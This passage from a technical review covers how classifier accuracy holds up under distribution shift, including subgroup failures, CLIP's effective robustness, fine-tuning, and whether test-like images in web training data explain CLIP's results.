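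As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier correctly answers "positive" because an input's total score is +2. The score includes 1,000 nuisance features with a weight of 0.01 each, and the shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. The total falls by about 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3. It ends up near −3, so the classifier wrongly answers "negative". With 100 such features, the total would fall by only about 0.5 and the answer would stay correct.

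Wrong labels can reduce accuracy on shifted data because a classifier that must fit a mislabelled example has little to rely on except nuisance features, which are unrelated to the task. At a constant rate of mislabelling, a bigger dataset contains more of these examples, and in simulations by Sanyal and colleagues it led the classifier to use more nuisance features. Accuracy on the original distribution rose with dataset size with or without label noise, but accuracy on shifted data fell with size when the labels were noisy.

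In the second study, *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) used natural changes in the data and left the labels alone. They trained models on eight real tasks with tabular data (rows and columns of measurements), including predicting weather, flight delays, bank fraud and the cooking time of orders, and increased the training set from 10,000 rows to around ten million. In seven of the tasks the shifted test set came from a later period than the training data, and in the eighth it consisted of different search queries. They scored the models by prediction error or, for yes-or-no tasks, by average precision, a measure suited to rare events.

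When Rubachev and colleagues chose each model's settings and stopping point using shifted validation data, more training data helped most models on most tasks, even on the shifted test sets. They then made these choices using validation data from the same distribution as the training set. This made little difference below about a million rows. With more rows, neural networks on the weather, flight delay and cooking time tasks kept improving on the original data but got worse on the shifted data. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, usually showed smaller gains or a mild decline.

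Training 95,700 networks of different sizes revealed part of the reason. On the original data, bigger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the training set. On the shifted data, a network with about 100,000 parameters did as well as any on most tasks. So as the training set grew, choosing a model by its accuracy on original validation data and choosing one by its accuracy on shifted validation data led to increasingly different models.

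They also tested TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that takes the training rows as context at prediction time and needs no further training. They made the shifts harsher for this test. In the flight delay task, for example, the training rows came only from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and the test rows came from 2024. Adding 5,000 to 40,000 rows from a period closer to the test data improved TabPFN's results, but its performance still declined as the number of old rows increased. An ordinary network that used the same newer rows only to choose its settings gave steadier results, and 5,000 newer rows worked almost as well as 40,000.

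In both studies, the extra data came from the same source as the original data, so the results show the effect of dataset size, not variety. They are evidence against the idea that a larger dataset is safer regardless of what it contains. Adding new kinds of data might have a different effect.

### Averages that hide subgroups

If higher test accuracy can accompany lower accuracy on shifted data, the near-perfect lines relating the two in so many benchmarks need explaining. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute them to flaws in the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Researchers built these test sets to find out whether models can cope when a spurious correlation fails, but many of the sets contain no shift that makes such a correlation misleading. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks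 for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a strong line should not appear if the link between the answer and some feature that does not cause it reverses or becomes much less reliable in the shifted data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets "guarantees accurate performance in deployment".

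This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks as tests of spurious correlation, but it weakens the line less as a practical guide. Satellite images taken a few years later are a change that real users would face, and the line held there. A developer needs to know which sort of change is coming, and benchmarks chosen because they show reversals would be no more help with that than benchmarks chosen because they fit the line.

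Salaudeen led a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that reversals can be present even where a line holds. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used a search procedure, OODSelect, to look for a subset of the shifted examples on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. For a chosen subset size, OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation between original accuracy and accuracy on the subset as negative as possible.

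Models that detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormal finding were trained on four collections of X-rays, and the shifted data came from a fifth. The correlation between the models' original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 of them. For the other shifts, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) made up about half of a set of online comments, 40% of the slides from one Camelyon17 hospital and only 6% of a set of sketches.

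Accuracy can fall on three quarters of the images and still rise overall. In a hypothetical example, a developer replaces a model with one that has higher original accuracy. Accuracy drops by 2 points on the 77% of images in the subset and rises by 10 points on the rest. The average rises by about 0.8 points, but the new model is less accurate on the images of most patients.

Searching so many possible subsets is bound to turn up some pattern by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The pattern therefore belongs to the images rather than to particular models. It was weaker but still present when the two groups shared no type of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the whole set, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the procedure does not just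 select hard or mislabelled cases. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the line "can be" an artefact of averaging.

The subsets are harder to interpret than to find. The chest X-ray subset differed modestly from the full set in its proportions of patients by sex, race and certain conditions. For example, one category of pleural disease had a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall. Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe what set the subsets apart in other datasets, but the descriptions were not reliable. Nobody has yet shown that a hospital could identify the affected patients before it had labels for them.

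Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from web-scale images and text as CLIP does, without any further training on these tasks. On the selected subsets, the models' accuracy on the original data correlated positively with their accuracy on the shifted data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on the original data, so both test sets may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, since many of the datasets are public, the models may have trained on all of them. OODSelect also chose the subsets to expose weaknesses in a different group of models, so a search directed at the vision-language models might find other weaknesses.

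### Knowing in advance whether a line will hold

All these studies had labels for the shifted data. A firm deciding in September whether to trust its model in December has no labels for the December data, so it would want some other sign of whether the linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data will hold.

The size of a shift seems to explain only part of whether test accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data. Teney and colleagues informally order the possible patterns by shift size. Mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones a vertical band or a falling line, and extreme ones a flat line on which no model does well. This fits the contrast between ImageNet-V2 and Camelyon17, but the noise experiment on CIFAR-10 produced a strong linear fit and a weak one from shifts of similar size. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the shifted examples farthest from the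 original ones, as measured by CLIP embeddings. The correlation often stayed positive on these examples, and this method never found the reversals that OODSelect found. The distance between inputs doesn't measure whether a feature still goes with the same answer.

Another approach measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which doesn't require labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, so developers can fit that line on unlabelled data and use it to estimate shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this worked almost perfectly without spurious correlation. With spurious correlation, the points for accuracy formed a crescent instead of a line, and the points for agreement formed another crescent above it. An estimate based on agreement would then tend to be too high, because models that have learned the same shortcut agree with each other when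 they are wrong.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports the same weakness in a wider range of methods for predicting shifted performance. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involved a strong spurious correlation. On subgroups without one, five of the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 (1 is a perfect ranking). The available predictors thus work where the linear relationship between test accuracy and shifted accuracy would probably have held anyway, and they do not detect where it fails.

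Some of the missing information has to come from outside the unlabelled inputs. It can come from knowing how the data was collected. If a hospital knows that its old slides from sick patients mostly came from one scanner, it has reason to expect its model to do worse when the scanner changes. It can also come from past shifts. Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a line for shifts similar to those that have already produced one, so the parcel firm could check whether its models' accuracies fell on a line when last summer turned to winter. A modest labelled sample from the new conditions would be better still, and the tabular results suggest that 5,000 examples can be enough to choose between models.

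To settle the general question, researchers would have to take a varied set of real shifts and predict, before collecting labels, whether a line will appear, what its slope will be, and for which subgroups it will fail. They could use only unlabelled inputs and records of how the data were collected, and would then check their predictions against the labels. The test would need models from many stages of training, including some with less than the best original accuracy, because Teney and colleagues showed how easily a narrow selection of models hides a reversal. The closest example in the work above is the CIFAR-10 noise experiment, in which a theory correctly predicted what would restore the line, but that experiment tested only one artificial change to one dataset.

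## What makes CLIP and similar models robust

If a model falls on the line, its ordinary test score predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Models above the line do better than predicted, and there were very few of them before CLIP appeared in 2021. Later experiments traced most of CLIP's advantage to the images in its training data and little of it to the captions. They also showed that the size of the advantage depends on which test set is treated as the original, and that further training on a specific task tends to remove the advantage.

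### Effective robustness

Take one model with 80% accuracy on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one, and a second with 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, but the shift cost it 14 points and cost the first only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that a measure of robustness has to control for original accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model with others that do equally well on the original data:

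effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

Here β is the baseline, the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same original accuracy. Taori and colleagues obtained it by fitting a line to 78 models trained on ImageNet without special robustness techniques. They fitted the line on the logit scale, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which stretches the ends of the accuracy range much as the probit scale does.

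For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the fitted line as

logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(original accuracy) − 0.4896

CLIP's best model gets 76.2% on ImageNet, or 3.2 right answers for every wrong one. The logarithm of 3.2 is 1.16, which the formula turns into 0.58. That corresponds to 64.2% on ImageNet-V2, so an ordinary model with CLIP's ImageNet score would lose 12 points. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP models lose only about 6 points. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is therefore about 70%, and its effective robustness is about 6 points.

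A technique can give a model high effective robustness and still make it less accurate on shifted data. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But it lowered overall accuracy so much that ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 models trained without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when a technique is applied. A useful technique improves both effective and relative robustness.

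Six points was a lot by the standards of 2020. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Robustness to artificial noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Two networks that used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, had 1.1 and −0.2 points. The first was among the best models of its day, and the extra data reduced its drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

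### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in several ways at once. Radford and colleagues had already found that the type and size of the network made no difference to its robustness, which left Fang and colleagues with five candidates:

1. the size of the training set, 400 million images;
2. the distribution of the training images;
3. captions, in place of class labels, during training;
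4. the written descriptions of the classes, called prompts, that CLIP uses at test time;
5. the contrastive loss, the name for CLIP's rule of matching each image to its own caption.

They ruled out training set size as the cause, based on earlier evidence. Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the images, and on subsets with only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left the models on the same line, and Miller and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. Taori and colleagues point out that all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet, so size could still start to matter once accuracy on the original data has nearly levelled off.

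To test the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural text. A 2011 release of ImageNet lists a web address for every image, and they used the Flickr addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 images from the standard ImageNet training set, and the text includes the class name for 94% of them.

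They then trained a ResNet-50 image network on these images in two ways. One model learned from the captions with CLIP's method and reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The other learned from the labels as an ordinary classifier and reached 48.7%. On most of the shifted sets, models of both kinds lay roughly on the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so learning from captions had added no robustness.

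The caption model's low score seems to come from the photographers' text. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a stock sentence naming the class, CLIP's method reached 50.5%, about the same as the classifier. They also tried starting from the text network that OpenAI had trained on all 400 million pairs, in case language helped only at that scale. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

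A second set of experiments removed the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. It contains 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. They then kept only the images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, and used that class as the label. This left 1.7 million images, 11.4% of the total, which they used to finish training the network as an ordinary classifier.

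| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR on images, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although the second never used a language model. Models trained on YFCC had consistently higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet.

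Fang and colleagues tested the role of prompts by running more than a hundred variations on a trained CLIP model. They used the standard templates, no template or random words, and they changed the class names and the number of templates. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random guesses can have the same effect. A classifier that gives CLIP's answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the 1,000 classes at random has an accuracy of about 38% on ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet-V2. The baseline ImageNet-V2 accuracy for a model that gets 38% on ImageNet is 28%, so this classifier's effective robustness is about 7 points, higher than CLIP's own 6, even though it is far less accurate. The gains from prompts were no larger than this kind of mixing would produce.

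The last candidate explanation was the contrastive loss. Several methods that learn from images alone by comparing them, including a later version of SimCLR, had little or no effective robustness after training on ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They think the captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on a very varied collection of images without labelling each one. Their evidence comes from ruling out other explanations and from small experiments. They could not retrain CLIP on OpenAI's unpublished data, and the YFCC models had only half of CLIP's accuracy. The results show that changing the images changes the robustness, but not which property of the images is responsible.

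### Mixing web sources

If varied images make a model robust, adding images from another source should make it more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models on six public collections: YFCC from Flickr, LAION and Conceptual Captions from general web pages, and others from Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Each collection supplied between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs, and all the models used a ResNet-50 as the image network.

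None of the six collections was best on every test. On ImageNet-V2, all of them produced the same line. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's home photographs. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead on renditions. The more carefully curated Wikipedia collection did not necessarily beat collections with minimal filtering.

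Next they combined sources. With 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the models' line lay between the lines of the two sources, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. If, say, LAION alone gave 8 points of effective robustness on some shift and YFCC alone gave 2, a mixture would give something in between. The pattern held when they used all 30 million pairs, so adding 15 million pairs from the worse source to the 15 million from the better one reduced effective robustness.

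Averaging the outputs of separately trained models had the same effect. An equal-weight combination of a YFCC model and a LAION model fell on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues used this to estimate the effect of adding a new source without training on the full mixture. They trained one model on the existing data and another on the new source, then averaged their outputs to estimate the mixture's line. They also found the same dilution in a simplified mathematical model.

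This is a problem for the coverage view, which suggests that a model trained on several sources combined will have the strengths of each. But effective robustness compares models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so a model trained on a larger mixture may still be more accurate on sketches than one trained on a smaller single source, because it is more accurate in general. A developer who does not know which shift is coming may also prefer moderate robustness to several shifts over high robustness to one. The experiments were also small, with at most 30 million training pairs compared with OpenAI's 400 million.

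### What fine-tuning does to the gain

Most firms fine-tune a pretrained model before using it, which means they continue training it on labelled examples of their own task. Whether the model then stays above the line depends on the task.

Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate than models trained from scratch, on both original and shifted data. For the CIFAR-10 reproductions and satellite images, the pretrained models fell on the same line as the others, so pretraining gave only the improvement that better test accuracy would predict. For the wildlife camera photographs, they fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ImageNet's photographs of objects from many angles may help a model cope with a camera in a new position, while satellite images are always taken from straight above, so experience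 with other viewpoints adds little. The penalty on large weights during fine-tuning also seemed to change the line for wildlife photographs.

They then tested models without fine-tuning. CIFAR-10's ten classes all have counterparts in ImageNet, so an ImageNet model can classify CIFAR-10 pictures if they are enlarged and the model's other classes are ignored. Used this way, the models lay above the CIFAR-10 line, closer to equal accuracy on the original test set and its reproduction. Two CLIP models also lay above the line, but only slightly. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself, which biases a model towards patterns specific to that dataset. But even models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 did worse on the reproduction, although people do about equally well on both sets.

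Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass over the data during fine-tuning, mainly in image classifiers pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 rose at first, then declined, and had vanished by the end of training. Models trained from random weights had almost none throughout. The same rise and fall occurred in models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models return to the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

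One model ended with no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Accuracy on the original and shifted sets kept rising while effective robustness fell, so stopping when effective robustness peaked would have meant accepting a less accurate model. For the parcel firm, fine-tuning on summer photographs would probably make the model better in both seasons. But accuracy would improve more in summer than in winter, so the firm's certificate, which depends on summer accuracy, would become a less reliable guide to winter accuracy.

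Near the peak, the pretrained models correctly classified some of the roughly 4.8% of ImageNet validation images that every model in the comparison group got wrong. The best JFT-pretrained model got 10% of these right (237 images from 198 classes), and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 images and found no pattern. They suggest that exposure to more varied data changes which images are hard for a model, and they found that further training on ImageNet makes its predictions more like those of other models again.

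They tried several ways to keep the gain. In one, they continued training an ImageNet-pretrained network on ImageNet images while fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, rather than to 39% without the ImageNet images, but its effective robustness did not improve. Keeping the original class labels did not help either. Fine-tuning on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images gave higher effective robustness but lower accuracy, and no schedule of easy and hard examples achieved both high effective robustness and high accuracy.

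Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested models on images in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. Zero-shot CLIP models went by shape more often than ordinary ImageNet models did. Fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened this tendency, and fine-tuning at higher image resolution weakened it further. One large CLIP model had 89% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning at 336 pixels and 88% after fine-tuning at 224. On a version of ImageNet repainted in other textures, it had 28% accuracy at 336 pixels and 32% at 224, so choosing between the two versions by ImageNet accuracy would favor the one that handles unfamiliar textures less well.

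These results help explain why CLIP stood out in 2021. Nearly all the earlier models with web-scale data that Taori and colleagues tested had been trained on ImageNet before they were evaluated, and CLIP had not. Andreassen and colleagues checked this explanation with a JFT-pretrained classifier that had no language component, matching its classes to ImageNet's instead of fine-tuning it. The classifier was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP but had the same effective robustness. Broad data and skipping the final training on ImageNet therefore both seem to matter, though Fang and colleagues' five candidate explanations did not include the second.

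### The choice of reference test set

Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds the baseline predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. A model that has never trained on ImageNet is at a disadvantage on the ImageNet test set. This can lower its baseline and make its accuracy under shift look impressive by comparison.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of original test set can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the original test set, the YFCC models mostly had higher ImageNet-V2 accuracy than ImageNet models with the same original accuracy. The ImageNet models mostly had the advantage when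 the original set was instead made from held-out YFCC images, with labels matched from the captions.

An example with invented numbers, roughly in line with the fitted baseline, shows how both results can be true. A model trained on ImageNet and a model trained on YFCC each get 40% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, the ImageNet model gets 30% and the YFCC model gets 34%, so the YFCC model seems more robust. But the YFCC model also gets 45% on the YFCC test set, where the ImageNet model gets far less. An ImageNet-trained model would have to be much better overall to reach 45% there, perhaps getting 60% on ImageNet and 47% on ImageNet-V2. At equal YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet-trained model is 13 points ahead on ImageNet-V2.

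Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both test sets at once. Their baseline predicts shifted accuracy from accuracy x on the first reference set and accuracy y on the second:

logit(predicted accuracy) = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c

The fit is now a plane through a three-dimensional plot instead of the original method's line, and a model's effective robustness is its height above the plane. The plane is fitted to models trained for this purpose on each dataset separately and on mixtures of the two.

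The plane predicted accuracy under distribution shift much better than the line. In the comparison of ImageNet with LAION, the line explained 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch, while the plane explained 98% and 94%. The apparent advantage of the web-trained models mostly disappeared. For the YFCC models, it fell from an average of 2.6 percentage points to 0.8. The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION.

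| Shifted set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The reduction was just as large for bigger models that weren't used in the fit. Publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with ImageNet as the only reference and 1.3 points with both references. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers after controlling for accuracy on both kinds of data.

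The released LAION models were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R. The largest average gain was for models fine-tuned on ImageNet whose weights were then averaged with those from before fine-tuning. With LAION pretraining, these models were 4.7 points above the plane, so weight averaging may preserve some of the robustness that ordinary fine-tuning loses. Shi and colleagues leave the question open because an averaged model's training distribution is unclear.

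Their method has two limits that matter for CLIP. It needs a test set from each model's training distribution, so outsiders cannot apply it to models trained on private data, including OpenAI's original CLIP. It also assumes that ordinary web images are much closer to ImageNet than sketches or renditions are. If the LAION test images include sketches and cartoons, a model's accuracy on them already reflects what it learned from such pictures, and including that accuracy in the baseline subtracts part of the benefit the method is meant to detect. Shi and colleagues raise a similar concern, noting that the "shifted" sets may be less of a shift for models with web-scale training.

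There is good reason to prefer the plane for judging whether CLIP's training produces a general ability to handle new data, and on that measure there is little sign that it does. A firm that has a certificate from ImageNet-like photographs and expects a different kind of picture in use cares about the size of the drop. The two-reference baseline does not change that drop, and an ImageNet-trained model still loses about twice as much accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as CLIP does. But Shi and colleagues' result means the firm cannot assume the same small drop from any other starting point.

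### Particular kinds of visual change

A single robustness score can hide weaknesses on particular kinds of image. To look for these, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended their earlier study to 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 fine-tuned ones and 127 other ImageNet classifiers in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. They used ImageNet-X, which labels what is unusual about each ImageNet validation image, such as the object's pose or the lighting. For each of ten factors, they fitted a line relating accuracy on all the images to accuracy on the images with that factor, and checked which models were above the line.

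CLIP models were more robust than the others to objects that were smaller or larger than usual, to unusual colours, shapes and textures, and to unusual varieties of an object. They were less robust to unusual poses and to objects only partly in view, and about the same on backgrounds. These weaknesses could matter in a warehouse, where parcels may lie at any angle and partly cover one another.

The pattern here also depended on the training source, with CLIP models trained on LAION doing better on shape than those trained on OpenAI's data, and worse on pose and background. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that more data from the same source makes a model more accurate but not more robust. It does not quite match Andreassen and colleagues' finding that pretraining on larger portions of JFT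 raised the peak of effective robustness during fine-tuning, but they tested models partway through fine-tuning, while Tu and colleagues' CLIP models had not been fine-tuned.

Tu and colleagues also tested newer designs. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different training rule, was more robust, but its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. LLaVA connects a CLIP-style image network to a large language model and answers questions about pictures. On artificially generated images with odd backgrounds, textures or materials, it could outperform CLIP alone in hard cases, though the gain depended on which language model it used. Fang and colleagues had found no benefit from language in training or prompt wording, but had not tested a system that reasons about a picture in words after seeing it.

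Zero-shot CLIP's confidence scores were not consistently more accurate than those of other ImageNet models, contrary to an earlier finding. This matters to a firm that wants its model to pass doubtful parcels to a person. Tu and colleagues' earlier paper found that rescaling the scores on a labelled sample first helps. After rescaling on ImageNet, CLIP's scores stayed reasonably accurate on the shifted sets, and were more accurate there than those of the other groups of models.

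## Whether the test material was already in the training data

Fang and colleagues could not tell which property of CLIP's training images made it robust. One candidate is domain contamination, meaning that the training set contained sketches, cartoons and paintings similar to those in the test sets. Radford and colleagues' search for copies would have missed such images. Researchers in Tübingen have since removed the training images most like the test images and retrained CLIP, then repeated the experiment with nearly all the sketches and paintings removed. They later built test images of a kind that hardly exists on the web.

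### Deleting the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first measured how similar the training images are to the test images. They scored each pair of images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, the lists of numbers CLIP produces for them, so identical images score 1. Images with a high score usually share both subject and style. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M and the most similar one in ImageNet's training set.

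For 98% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, the closest match was in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet's training set. Near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches appeared in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. For ImageNet's validation photographs, the closest match was in LAION-400M only 17% of the time. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that were closer to LAION-400M images, recognising 35% of those with no similar counterpart there and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

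This pattern could also arise because objects that people often draw are easy to recognise. To measure how much the close matches contribute, the group deleted images from LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its internal duplicates, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Deleting the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on that set far more than deleting the same number at random. Deleting the least similar images barely lowered it. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to six ImageNet test sets averaged 50.7% on those sets, against 51.1% for a model trained on all of LAION-400M. The other three quarters of LAION-400M therefore added almost nothing to accuracy on these commonly reported test sets.

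Deletions on this scale also take out many images that are only loosely like the test images, so the group looked for a more precise cut. A model trained on ImageNet has never seen a picture closer to a given sketch than the closest one in ImageNet. They imposed the same limit on the web data:

1. For each test image, record its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set. The group calls the full set of these values the similarity gap.
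2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than the recorded value.
3. Include ImageNet's own training images, with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name, so that each test image has the same closest match in both collections.
4. Train a new CLIP model on the result.

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6 to it. A LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.8 would be removed, and a photograph of a teapot with a similarity of 0.5 would stay.

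For ImageNet-Sketch, this rule deleted 8.3 million images, about 4% of the collection, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R it deleted 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the other four test sets, which consist of photographs, it deleted fewer than 400,000 images and accuracy barely changed.

The pruned CLIP model reached 68.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet-trained model with that accuracy would get roughly 14% of the sketches right, according to the baseline used to calculate effective robustness. A ResNet-101 with 77.2% on ImageNet got 27.6% of them right. The pruned CLIP did far better than both, although its training data was no closer to the test sketches than theirs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better, which is the transfer view.

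Their deletion rule equalised the distance to the closest training image, but it left very different numbers of images just beyond that distance. The pruned collection still had 8.9 million images within about a tenth of the cutoff for at least one sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. If many of those 8.9 million were also sketches, the model was trained on many examples of the style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that, for a test sketch of a dog, their rule removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals. They also wrote that they were not measuring true out-of-distribution performance. To do that, they would have had to label every training image as a sketch or not, and they did not know how to classify tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs.

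### Sorting photographs from renditions

In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan et al. classified an image as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled an image ambiguous if it had elements of both or neither, as in a photograph of a tattooed hand.

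One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the images and kept two. The one they used to pick out natural images started from a CLIP model and sorted images into the three groups. The one they used to pick out renditions estimated how much more likely an image was under one group than under the rest.

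Mayilvahanan et al. cared most about precision, the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Accepting only the most confident predictions can raise precision, so they set each classifier's confidence threshold where precision was 98% on a separate set of labelled images. As a result, recall, the share of the images in a group that the classifier finds, was low. The first classifier found 41% of the natural images and the second found 35% of the renditions. This trade-off makes sense for the experiment because a missed photograph only makes the training set smaller, but a sketch among the photographs defeats the set's purpose.

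On a further set of test images, the precision for natural images was 95%. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million selected images would not be clean photographs. Any renditions among them would have helped the model recognise renditions, making the effect of removing renditions look smaller than it is.

The classifiers also explained the 2023 result. The table gives the share of renditions in three training sets. The strict figures count only the most confident classifications and are lower bounds. The other figures use the classifiers' default settings.

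| Training set | Images | Renditions, strict | Renditions, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M after the 2023 pruning for all six test sets | 187.5 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet training set | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The pruning removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions, leaving about 12 million. Hardly any copies of the test images remained, but the model still trained on many images in their style.

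Many of the test sets were also mixed. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. The team also used DomainNet, which has 345 classes of object in six styles (photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick, very simple drawings). One in ten of the paintings they sampled from it was a natural image. They ran their classifiers over all the test sets and kept only the images that clearly belonged, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 15,800.

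### CLIP without renditions

Mayilvahanan et al. used the classifiers to extract LAION-Natural (57 million natural images) and LAION-Rendition (16 million renditions) from LAION-200M. They trained a mid-sized CLIP model from scratch on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on the same number of images, some of which were renditions. The accuracies below are averages over five natural and seven rendition test sets, all cleaned.

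| Training data (57 million pairs) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
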